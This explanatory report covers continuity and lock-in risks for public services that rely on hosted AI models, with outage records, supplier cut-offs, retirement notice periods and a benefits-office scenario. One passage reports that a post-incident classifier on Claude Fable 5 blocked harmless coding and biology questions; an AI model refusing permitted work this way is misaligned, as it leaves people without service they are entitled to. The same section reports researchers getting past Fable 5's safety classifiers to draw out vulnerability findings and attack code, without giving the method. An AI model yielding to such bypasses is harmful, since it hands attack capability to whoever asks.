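# Continuity and lock-in when critical services depend on outside AI models

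## How a service comes to depend on someone else's model

A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, on which other organizations build their own services. Hospitals, banks, armies and government offices now use these models for routine tasks like drafting notes, sorting complaints and summarizing mail. Few of them own the model they use. One company trained it, another may run it, and the organization using it pays to send it text over the internet.

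A service that depends on an outside model may be disrupted if the model is withdrawn or changed. The customer may also face lock-in, staying with a supplier it would otherwise leave because switching is too expensive or difficult. The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, and the Pentagon's removal of Claude showed that both risks are real. Buyers of ordinary software have long protected themselves against similar risks through arrangements such as escrow, in which a neutral third party holds a deposit and releases it to the customer if agreed events occur. How well these protections work for hosted models depends on what the customer holds, which is very little.

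### Weights, and what a request does

A foundation model is a network of simple computing units. During training, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text and adjusts the strength of the connections between units whenever the output is wrong. These strengths are numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so for practical purposes the weights are the model. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a hospital or ministry rents one instead. Some developers publish their weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on such releases, defines these open-weight models as ones that others can reuse, modify or adapt. Other developers keep their weights private and sell only the model's answers.

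The customer's software sends text and the name of a model to a server through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. The server holds a copy of the model's weights in the memory of specialized chips. It splits the text into short fragments, calculates a likely next fragment, adds that to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Then it sends the answer back. The customer has the text it sent and the answer, but no part of the model reaches its machines.

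### One letter's route

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 letters each working day, and a hosted model summarizes each one so that a clerk reads a paragraph instead of several pages. Without the model, the clerks can handle 2,000 letters a day. If the model changes, the office needs 16 weeks to revalidate the service, which means testing it and approving it again. These figures are invented, but the daily volume is plausible. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a transparency notice from November 2025, describes a tool that scans about 25,000 documents a day.

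Suppose the office scans a letter. The office is the deployer, the organization that uses the model in its own service. It decides which letters go to the model and what a clerk does with the summary. It can also switch the system off, but it has almost no say over what happens further up the supply chain.

The office probably gets its summaries from a case-management product it bought from a software supplier, and the letter reaches the model through the supplier's account. The supplier chose the model and wrote the instructions that go with each letter. It can change either in a routine release, drop the feature, or go out of business. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic may suspend all of a customer's access if the customer "or any User" breaks the usage rules. Here the customer is the supplier and the office is one of perhaps hundreds of users, so misuse by another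 client could in principle stop the office's summaries. A provider would probably try to deal with that client first, but the contract does not require it to.

Next comes the host, the company whose servers run the model. This is often a large cloud firm that sets its own dates for retiring models. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives September 8, 2027, as the earliest date on which Amazon's cloud division may stop offering that OpenAI model. A host's dates can differ from the developer's by months. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) records that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's service listed the model until September 10, which gave Amazon's customers another 143 days. A host can also have an outage or close a customer's account, and the developer may disclaim responsibility. In its terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) had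 customers acknowledge that it was not responsible for Google's platform.

The provider is at the top. It develops the model, controls its weights and decides which hosts may offer it. Until April 27, 2026, Microsoft was the only cloud company that could offer OpenAI's API, the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that day. A provider can also end its relationship with a customer. Anthropic may terminate service to customers who buy directly for convenience on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. It may suspend access if there is an attack, the law prohibits the service, its own costs rise materially, or one of its vendors cuts it off. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension but accepts no liability for the consequences.

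Even in the orderly case, the 30 days' notice covers about a quarter of the 16 weeks the benefits office needs to approve a replacement. These are standard terms, and a large buyer may get better ones in a signed agreement, but the office has no agreement with the provider, only its supplier or the host does.

It can be hard to know which organizations a service depends on. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to chart links between about 9,700 organizations. Some of the links are indirect. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reaches OpenAI's models through a Microsoft license, and IBM rents OpenAI's models when a client's application needs a larger model. A shock to one heavily used organization can spread to all the organizations that depend on it, directly or indirectly. The map is incomplete because private deals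 don't appear in public documents, so a public office would have to ask its supplier about them.

### Between the weights and the answer

Even when nothing is shut down, the responses the office gets depend on several components besides the model's weights. The companies that run those components can change them without changing the weights.

- The system prompt is a block of instructions that the provider, the host or the software supplier places ahead of the customer's text. A new line about tone or length can change every summary.
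- Safety classifiers are separate filters that inspect requests or answers and can block them. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request comes back as a normal response that carries a refusal marker, and no error appears. Software that watches only for errors could therefore file a letter as summarized when it has no summary. Hosts may add filters too: Microsoft applies content filtering by default to OpenAI models that do not have it on OpenAI's own API, Abraham and Bucknall note.
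- Routing determines which server, and sometimes which model or configuration, handles a request. None of the nine providers in that study disclosed the route in its responses.
- Numerical precision is the number of digits with which the host stores each weight. Fewer digits save memory and money and can shift the answers. Two hosts, Together AI and Groq, serve the same open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Together AI publishes the precision it uses, a four-bit format, and Groq does not.

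So two hosts can sell the same weights under the same name and return different summaries of the same letter.

### Snapshots and aliases

The model name in a request also affects whether the model can change. A snapshot is one fixed, dated version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot without the customer changing anything. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. An office that sends its letters to the alias has agreed, perhaps without noticing, to use whichever snapshot the provider points it at next.

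The length of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model behind it can change. Anthropic dropped the dates from its model names starting with its 4.6 generation, and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot even though it looks like the older alias. The only safe way to tell is to read each provider's documentation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten releases, by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

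Pinning a service to a snapshot, a fixed version of a model, protects it from some changes but not all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation recommends snapshots for keeping performance and behavior consistent. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model's name, but it warns that updates to surrounding parts, such as the router and safety classifiers, occasionally produce minor differences in behavior. Every snapshot also has its own retirement date, so pinning a version doesn't extend how long the service can use it.

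### The contrast with installed software

By contrast, if the benefits office bought a payroll program ten years ago and installed it on its own server, the program will still calculate wages the morning after its maker goes bankrupt. Nobody will fix its bugs and the office will eventually have to replace it, but the office can choose when. Customers have also had control over updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that developers traditionally receive changes to the software they rely on as numbered versions, which they test before choosing to adopt them. A hosted model can change without a new version number or a decision by the customer.

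The contrast has limits, since some providers let customers install software. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow a customer to run certain OpenAI software on its own machines, but only during the contract and only for use with OpenAI's services. The customer must delete every copy when the contract ends. Continuity therefore requires both a working copy and a lasting right to use it, and the payroll program provides both only if the office bought a license without an end date.

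An open-weight model is more like the payroll program. The tool at the Department for Work and Pensions uses BART, a model of about 406 million weights from Facebook's AI laboratory that anyone can download. Facebook cannot take back a copy the department already has. The department still depends on Amazon, whose cloud runs the system, but it could move the same model elsewhere.

### When a service is critical

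A service is critical to the extent that people are harmed when it stops, the harm starts soon, and nobody can do the work by hand in the meantime. Drafting press releases meets none of these criteria to any great degree. Benefits letters are harder to judge, because most can wait but a few are urgent. A change of address may sit for a week without much harm. But the Department for Work and Pensions' scanner also checks letters for signs of suicide risk and domestic abuse, and *White Mail The DWP's automated letter reader*, a Guardian article (Booth, 2025), describes pleas for help from very vulnerable people buried in the daily post. Even a day's delay may be too long for those letters, and nobody knows which ones they are until someone has read them.

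The hypothetical office's weakest point is its manual substitute. If the summaries stop, 8,000 letters go unread on the first day. After five working days the backlog would be 40,000, which would take all the clerks twenty days to clear even if no new mail arrived. Clerks who have read only summaries for a few years may also read full letters more slowly than they used to, so they might not manage 2,000 a day. The real department receives more mail but is better placed, because it kept its existing casework process when it added the scanner. If the scanner failed, the department would lose an early warning, but the letters would still go through the usual process.

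Continuity means that the summaries keep coming, from a model that behaves like the one the office approved. It is easily confused with security, which concerns whether an attacker can read the letters or tamper with the system, and with accuracy, which concerns whether the summaries are right. A provider can withdraw a model that is both secure and highly accurate. The aims can also conflict. A provider that suspends access to contain an attack protects security but interrupts the summaries, and a more accurate replacement may be unwelcome because it starts the office's 16 weeks again.

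The supply can therefore fail the benefits office in three ways. The model can stop answering with little or no notice, the provider or the host can retire it on an announced date, or it can start answering differently, whether or not anyone tells the office.

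## Sudden loss of access

A sudden loss of access occurs when a model stops answering with little or no notice. What counts as little notice depends on the customer. The benefits office needs 16 weeks to approve a replacement, so a week's warning would give it time to prepare the clerks but do little else. A provider that announces a retirement date months ahead causes a different problem, even if some customers still run out of time.

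A critical service may suddenly lose access to an outside AI model because of a technical outage, a supplier that cuts off a customer, the insolvency of a company in the supply chain, or a government order.

| Cause | Notice | Who loses access | Duration | The model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | None | Anyone whose requests reach the faulty servers, often only part of the time | Minutes to hours | Unchanged |
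| Cut-off by a supplier | Days in one case; 30 days if Anthropic ends a standard contract for convenience | One customer, and everyone who uses its product | Weeks, or for good | Still runs for everyone else |
| Insolvency | Uncertain | All customers of the failed company | Possibly for good | The weights survive, but perhaps nobody runs them |
| Government order | None in the largest case so far | Everyone the order covers, and possibly others | 19 days in that case | The provider keeps it and may bring it back changed |

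### Outages

Outages are common and usually short. Pingoru's *Claude API Outage History*, a log that copies entries from Anthropic's status page, lists 104 incidents between March 18 and early October 2026, or about one every two days. The 25 incidents from July 26 to October 1 had a median length of 79 minutes, and many affected only one or two models. The logged lengths can overstate the disruption. Pingoru lists a September 29 incident as lasting 2 hours and 5 minutes, but Anthropic put the actual disruption at 59 minutes. Some incidents don't involve the models themselves. On October 1, credits that customers had bought were slow to appear in their accounts, so some requests failed for insufficient balance.

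A few outages last most of a working day. OpenAI traced one that began at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on June 9, 2025, to a routine update. A scheduled job restarted the program that manages network connections on many of its servers. The program clashed with another networking tool, and the servers lost their network routes. OpenAI had no emergency tool to reconnect them quickly, so its engineers had to reinstall the system software on the affected servers. The API recovered fully at 12:30 p.m. the next day, almost 13 hours after the outage began, and the remaining services took until 3 p.m.

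At the peak, about a quarter of API requests failed. The worst period ran from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. in California, or 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. in London, so a British office would have had trouble for most of its working day. If the benefits office had sent all 10,000 letters at the peak failure rate, about 2,500 would have failed at the first attempt. As long as someone noticed which letters failed, the office could have managed by having clerks read 2,000 of them by hand and retrying the rest later.

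Claude had an outage on March 27, 2026 that lasted about nine and a half hours, from the first notice at 06:59 UTC to the end of the incident at 16:30 (Anthropic, *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6*, 2026). A networking fault had disrupted communication between parts of the system that runs the models, and Anthropic fixed it by moving the work to healthy machines. Anthropic published no peak error rate, so it's hard to say whether this outage was worse than OpenAI's. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also began to fail more than four hours after the first notice, so a customer that had moved its work there from Opus 4.6 could have run into errors again. The outage also affected Claude for Government, the public-sector edition.

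When an outage ends, the same model comes back, and the office has nothing to approve again.

### When a supplier cuts off a customer

A provider can cut one customer's access while the model runs normally for everyone else. In June 2025 Anthropic did this to Windsurf, a coding tool, now owned by Cognition, that offers models from several companies. According to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025), it lost nearly all the capacity it bought directly from Anthropic for three Claude models, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay. Other hosts offered the same models but could not supply enough capacity at such short notice. To ease the shortage, Windsurf removed direct access for free users, let people connect through their own Anthropic accounts, and cut the price of a Google model by a quarter.

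Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The behavior of Windsurf's users played no part. By July 16, about six weeks later, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the three it had lost.

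On August 1, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API because OpenAI's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the run-up to the release of GPT-5 (Crouse 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that it had only been testing a rival's model, which it called standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, so the cut-off was partial.

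A benefits office is unlikely to compete with Anthropic, but its software supplier might, or one of Anthropic's competitors might buy the supplier. The office could first hear of the deal when the summaries stop, and its own good conduct gives it little protection. A supplier has some protection if it already buys the same model from more than one host, as Windsurf did, but Windsurf's experience suggests that the second host needs enough spare capacity before the cut-off.

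### Insolvency

The effects of insolvency depend on which company fails. If the office's software supplier went bankrupt, the model would still run for other customers, but the office would need another way to reach it. If a host failed, another host might offer the same model. The provider's failure would be the most serious. Its servers would run only as long as somebody paid for chips, electricity and staff. The people winding up the company could sell the model's weights, but a buyer might want them for its own products and have no interest in serving the old customers.

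This is an inference from how bankruptcies usually go, since the well-documented losses of access have had other causes. A small software supplier is probably more likely to go bankrupt than one of the biggest AI providers. A recent funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), though a valuation isn't cash, and companies that spend heavily on computing can run short of money.

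### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use, with safety classifiers that block requests that look like hacking attempts.

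Researchers at Amazon got around those safeguards by prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Their report reached the US government. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

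CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A request to a hosted model identifies an account, which may belong to a company with thousands of users, but it doesn't normally reveal anyone's citizenship. Blocking foreign IP addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

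Requests that pass through other companies' software make the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that the restrictions may apply when a foreign employee reaches the model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated system. Lawyers call it a deemed export when a foreign national gets access to technology that stays in the country. For the benefits office, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of clerks who work for its customer's customer. Even perfect checks would have made little difference to an office outside the United States, because almost all its clerks would be foreign nationals under the order.

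Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so a customer could technically switch by changing the model name in its requests. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check, before switching, whether their validation procedures, promises to customers, data rules or sector regulations required a review of the substitute. It also advised them to look for hidden routes to the suspended models, such as aliases and vendors' routing rules.

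Anthropic complied but objected, arguing that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". In later tests, it found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the government's letter contained no technical case against which to weigh it. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, and asked for a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would also help customers if it gave them some warning.

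Whether a buyer could have foreseen the order depends on why the government issued it. Kahn reports that some observers saw it as punishment for Anthropic's earlier falling-out with the Pentagon. Others thought Anthropic had invited it. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. If Girnus is right, buyers could partly foresee the risk, because it is highest for new models that their makers advertise as dangerous. The order did not affect Anthropic's older models, which fits his explanation but also fits the view that it was punishment.

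On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own platforms, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait somewhat longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A report by Amazon's own researchers had led to the order.

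Fable 5 returned with a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. Summaries of benefits letters would seldom involve code, but some letters describe illnesses, so the biology refusals could affect them. An office that had approved the June 9 version would have to decide whether to repeat part of its 16 weeks of tests because of the new filter and the different model answering some requests.

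Fable 5 was only three days old when Anthropic disabled it, so the episode is poor evidence of how much harm a suspension can do. Few organizations could have built a critical service on it by then, and the benefits office would have been in the first week of its tests. Greenberg Traurig thought the order might matter most to companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. The damage could be far greater if a government removed a model that hospitals had used for a year. The speed of the shutdown is more relevant to older models, because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on the day the order arrived and that step did not depend on the model's age.

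### The European Commission's powers

The US government used export controls, which it had not previously been known to apply to a particular frontier model. In the European Union, the main law on AI, the AI Act, provides for the withdrawal of models. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

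The European route will probably be slower than the American one. Before requesting a measure under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may start a formal dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter. In its answers on enforcement, the Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as its first choice. But this dialogue is optional, and Article 93 sets no notice period for organizations that use the model.

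On September 11, 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Such an order would apply to the EU market. Providers can block users by country much more easily than by nationality, so an office in Lisbon might lose a model that an office in London kept.

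Governments can also act before a model is released. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to give the US government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider launch in July 2026. A delay before release may annoy people who are waiting for a model, but it doesn't interrupt any service.

### The backlog after twelve working days

Suppose that the benefits office had relied for a year on a model that became unavailable and returned on the same dates as Fable 5. The order came on a Friday evening, so the office would have had no summaries from Monday, June 15, through Tuesday, June 30. At 8,000 unread letters a day, the backlog would have reached 96,000 over those 12 working days.

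If the clerks read the letters in order of arrival, they would have finished 24,000 by the end of June 30, which covers all the mail from June 15 and 16 and 4,000 letters from June 17. A letter that arrived on June 18 would still be unread 12 days later. If one letter in every hundred was urgent, about 960 urgent letters would be unread.

The backlog would outlast the suspension by months. Once the model was back, it could summarize the old letters quickly, but the clerks would still have to read each summary and act on it while 10,000 new letters arrived every day. If a normal day's mail already fills their time, they could reduce the backlog only by working overtime. If they handled 11,000 letters a day, they would clear 1,000 old ones a day and finish in 96 working days, or more than four months. At 12,000 a day, they would finish in 48 working days.

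After one lost day, the smaller amount of overtime would clear the backlog in eight working days. If the model never came back, the office would need 80 working days to approve a replacement, and by then the backlog would be 640,000 letters. Its managers would probably not wait that long. They would be under pressure to use a model that nobody in the office had tested, and would have to decide whether its mistakes were likely to do more harm than leaving the letters unread.

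## Deprecation and retirement of models

Providers shut down most hosted models on a date they announce in advance. The announcement is called deprecation, and the shutdown is called retirement or, at some companies, end of life. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight Claude models that the company retired between January and November 2026. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, was retired exactly a year after the date in its name. An office that uses hosted models for five years should expect to replace them several times.

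### The stages of a model's life

Anthropic divides a model's life into four stages. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no more updates, and Anthropic may deprecate it later. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has recommended a replacement and usually set a retirement date. Once a model is retired, every request to it fails with a "not found" error.

Other companies use the same words differently. Amazon's "legacy" is close to Anthropic's "deprecated". Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, a legacy model has a fixed end date. At Microsoft, customers can't set up new deployments of a "deprecated" model, but existing ones work until retirement. Databricks, a data company that also hosts models, closes a legacy model to customers who haven't used it in the previous 30 days, according to its *AI models maintenance policy*. OpenAI now lists only three stages: active, deprecated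 and shutdown. Anyone reading a notice should look for the date on which requests will fail.

Installed software can keep running after its maker ends support. The office's payroll program, for example, would still calculate wages, whereas the hosted summaries stop on the date the provider or host chose.

### Notice periods

The table compares the minimum notice that six companies promise with the 16 weeks the benefits office needs to approve a replacement. Microsoft's policy for its model catalog describes the stages of retirement but sets no minimum notice. As of May 2026, Google Cloud announced a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version was out, and it also set no general minimum.

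| Company and type of model | Minimum notice | Against 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months | About 10 weeks to spare |
| OpenAI, specialized variants and image models | 3 months | 3 weeks short |
| OpenAI, preview models | Can be as little as 2 weeks | 14 weeks short |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days | More than 7 weeks short |
| AWS, most models | 6 months | About 10 weeks to spare |
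| AWS, some models launched since September 7, 2026 | 45 days | More than 9 weeks short |
| Databricks, longer period | 90 days | 3 weeks short |
| Databricks, shorter period | 30 days | Almost 12 weeks short |
| Google Cloud, its own stable models | None stated | Depends on the model |
| Microsoft, model catalog | None stated | Depends on the model |

OpenAI's minimums don't apply if safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. Preview models, which are early versions, carry the most risk. A reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* also puts Google's minimum for them at two weeks. Providers can postpone retirements too. In September 2026, Google moved the end of one image model from October 2, 2026, to March 15, 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

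### Sixty days against sixteen weeks

On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on June 15, which gave customers 62 days. OpenAI gave customers of gpt-4-0314, an early snapshot of GPT-4, six months. OpenAI's *Deprecations* dates the notice to September 26, 2025, and the shutdown to March 26, 2026.

If the benefits office gets the minimum 60 days' notice and starts testing a replacement the same day, the replacement will be ready 52 days after the old model stops. That gap contains about 37 working days, and at 8,000 unread letters a day the backlog would reach 296,000. Six months' notice would leave about ten weeks to spare, which is too short to test a second candidate from the beginning if the first one fails late. Since the office has to retest anyway, a retirement is also a convenient time to change supplier.

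Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after its release. The office could start testing a successor 16 weeks before that date instead of waiting for the notice, though it might then do the work sooner than necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had an earliest retirement date of October 15, 2026, and was still active in early December.

The choice of successor also matters, because the replacement may soon be retired. OpenAI recommended that customers of gpt-4-0314 move to GPT-5 or GPT-4.1. Eleven weeks after gpt-4-0314 shut down, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. A customer that moved to GPT-5 on the last possible day would have had less than nine months with it.

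The notice also has to reach the people who need it. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API and tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. The benefits office's software supplier would get the email, and it might pass it on late or drop the model long before the provider does. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave 25 days' notice that Copilot, its coding assistant, would drop the model on June 1, 2026. OpenAI did not announce the model's retirement from its API until October 14.

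Public institutions can withdraw models just as abruptly. RWTH Aachen, a German university, runs a service that gives its members access to several models. On March 19, 2026, it gave them 12 days' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would be removed on March 31 (RWTH Aachen IT Center, *Default Model Update*, 2026).

### The several endings of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. After strong protests, it restored the model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*. Software that used the API was unaffected, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted at the time that OpenAI had announced no plans to deprecate GPT-4o in the API. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised users ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI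 to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

The second removal came with 15 days' notice. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026), though that share doesn't show how much those users depended on it. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it until April 3 in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). OpenAI then moved those tools to the closest newer model automatically, so a team that missed the announcement would have kept getting answers, but from a model it had never tested.

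According to OpenAI's records, chatgpt-4o-latest was the only GPT-4o model name with an API end date in February 2026. The dated snapshots had later end dates, and the last two work until January 14, 2027. The title of VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* suggests instead that all access ended that month.

| Version of GPT-4o | Announced | Ends | Notice |
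|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, most users | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| API, chatgpt-4o-latest | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |
| API, gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 days |
| API, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 days |

The final 92 days are about half the six months' notice that OpenAI promises for generally available models, and its deprecation list gives no safety or compliance reason for the difference. GPT-4.1 got the same short notice. A user complained in a thread title on the OpenAI Developer Forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". If the benefits office had planned around the six-month policy, it would have been about three weeks short.

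### One model, several end dates

Claude 3 Haiku's retirement date is 143 days later in most Amazon regions than at Anthropic because the two companies set separate notice periods. Anthropic announced the retirement on February 19, 2026, and allowed 60 days. Amazon began its notice period 19 days later and allowed 184 days. Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* lists a third date, August 23.

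Amazon's retirement dates also differ by region. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Claude 3 Haiku was available until November 13 in Mumbai and Singapore and until November 27 in Canada. Amazon moved the model to legacy status in Mumbai and Singapore on October 10, only 34 days before its retirement there, although its policy promises at least six months.

A cloud host can also drop a model before its developer does. Google Cloud stopped offering Claude 3 Opus on August 1, 2025, after 32 days' notice, while Anthropic kept it running for another five months. Published retirement schedules can also differ between one company's services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer pointed out that Google listed no shutdown date for that model on one service and October 20, 2026, on another.

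The benefits office could gain time by moving to the host that keeps the model longest, although that host's filters and settings might change the summaries and would need some testing. Getting access is harder, because Amazon doesn't admit new customers to legacy models and Google offered its deprecated Claude models only to existing customers. The office's supplier would need to be using the model at the second host already. Occasional use might not be enough, because Amazon may cut off customers who leave a legacy model idle for 15 days. Amazon also warns customers to expect higher prices for older models, set by the developer, during at least the last three months before retirement.

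If a developer retires a model sooner than Databricks' own notice period allows, Databricks may temporarily send requests to a similar version at the same price. Between March 26 and June 7, 2026, it sent requests for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. This prevents an outage, but an office that needs the model it approved would have to notice the redirect and decide whether to accept the new model's answers.

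### Why providers retire models

An old model with few users still takes up chips that could run a newer one. Anthropic estimates in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, and it calls retiring old models necessary for releasing new ones.

The explanation is plausible, but price matters as well as chips. Amazon kept Claude 3 Haiku running for months after Anthropic stopped, and OpenAI tells customers that they may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. A large hospital group might be able to negotiate that, but a small benefits office that buys through a supplier probably couldn't.

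In an April 2026 email about a long list of retirements, OpenAI also cited better reliability and simpler model selection as reasons. The email is copied in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, where customers were unconvinced. Several were especially upset about losing fine-tuned models, which they had trained further on their own examples.

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It described this as a small, low-cost step that keeps open the option of offering old models again. Storing weights is cheap because they can be kept on a disk without occupying the chips used to answer requests.

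Anthropic's promise to preserve models gives customers no right to use them or receive their weights. It also covers only the company's lifetime, so it might lapse in an insolvency, when customers would need it most. Anthropic's reasons included research on old models, users' attachment to them, and uncertainty about whether models have interests of their own, but the aim was not to keep customers' services running.

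Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, but kept available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declined to promise the same for every future model. Without a binding promise from the provider, a customer that wants a retired model back would need its weights, which raises the question of whether they should be held in escrow.

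### Whether a better successor is good enough

Providers recommend newer models as safer and more capable, and a successor may also cost less. For many customers, these are reasons enough to switch. Old models can also have faults that are not worth keeping. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style, which would be a poor trait in a tool that advises patients.

An organization that approved a service on known error rates has built its checks around those errors. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 letters a day, 100 of them urgent. The old model fails to flag ten urgent letters, nine of them handwritten. Clerks therefore read every handwritten letter in full and catch those nine, so the office overlooks only one. A new model fails to flag only four, but all four are typed, so the clerks don't catch them. The office now overlooks four urgent letters a day instead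 of one, even though the new model makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

The figures are invented, but the same thing could happen in a hospital that sorts referrals or a bank that looks for fraud. Testing would reveal the problem, and the office could then redesign its checks and end up better off with the new model. The objection is a good reason to replace models eventually, but the office would still need more time than a short notice period allows.

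Some customers can't simply switch to the recommended successor. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* describes a family wellness app whose data must stay in Canada, while the newer Gemini models appeared to be available only through global, US or EU processing. *Is GPT 4.1 Mini API getting retired?* objects that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are not a direct replacement for a fast, literal and predictable model. These are individual forum complaints, so they don't show how common such problems are.

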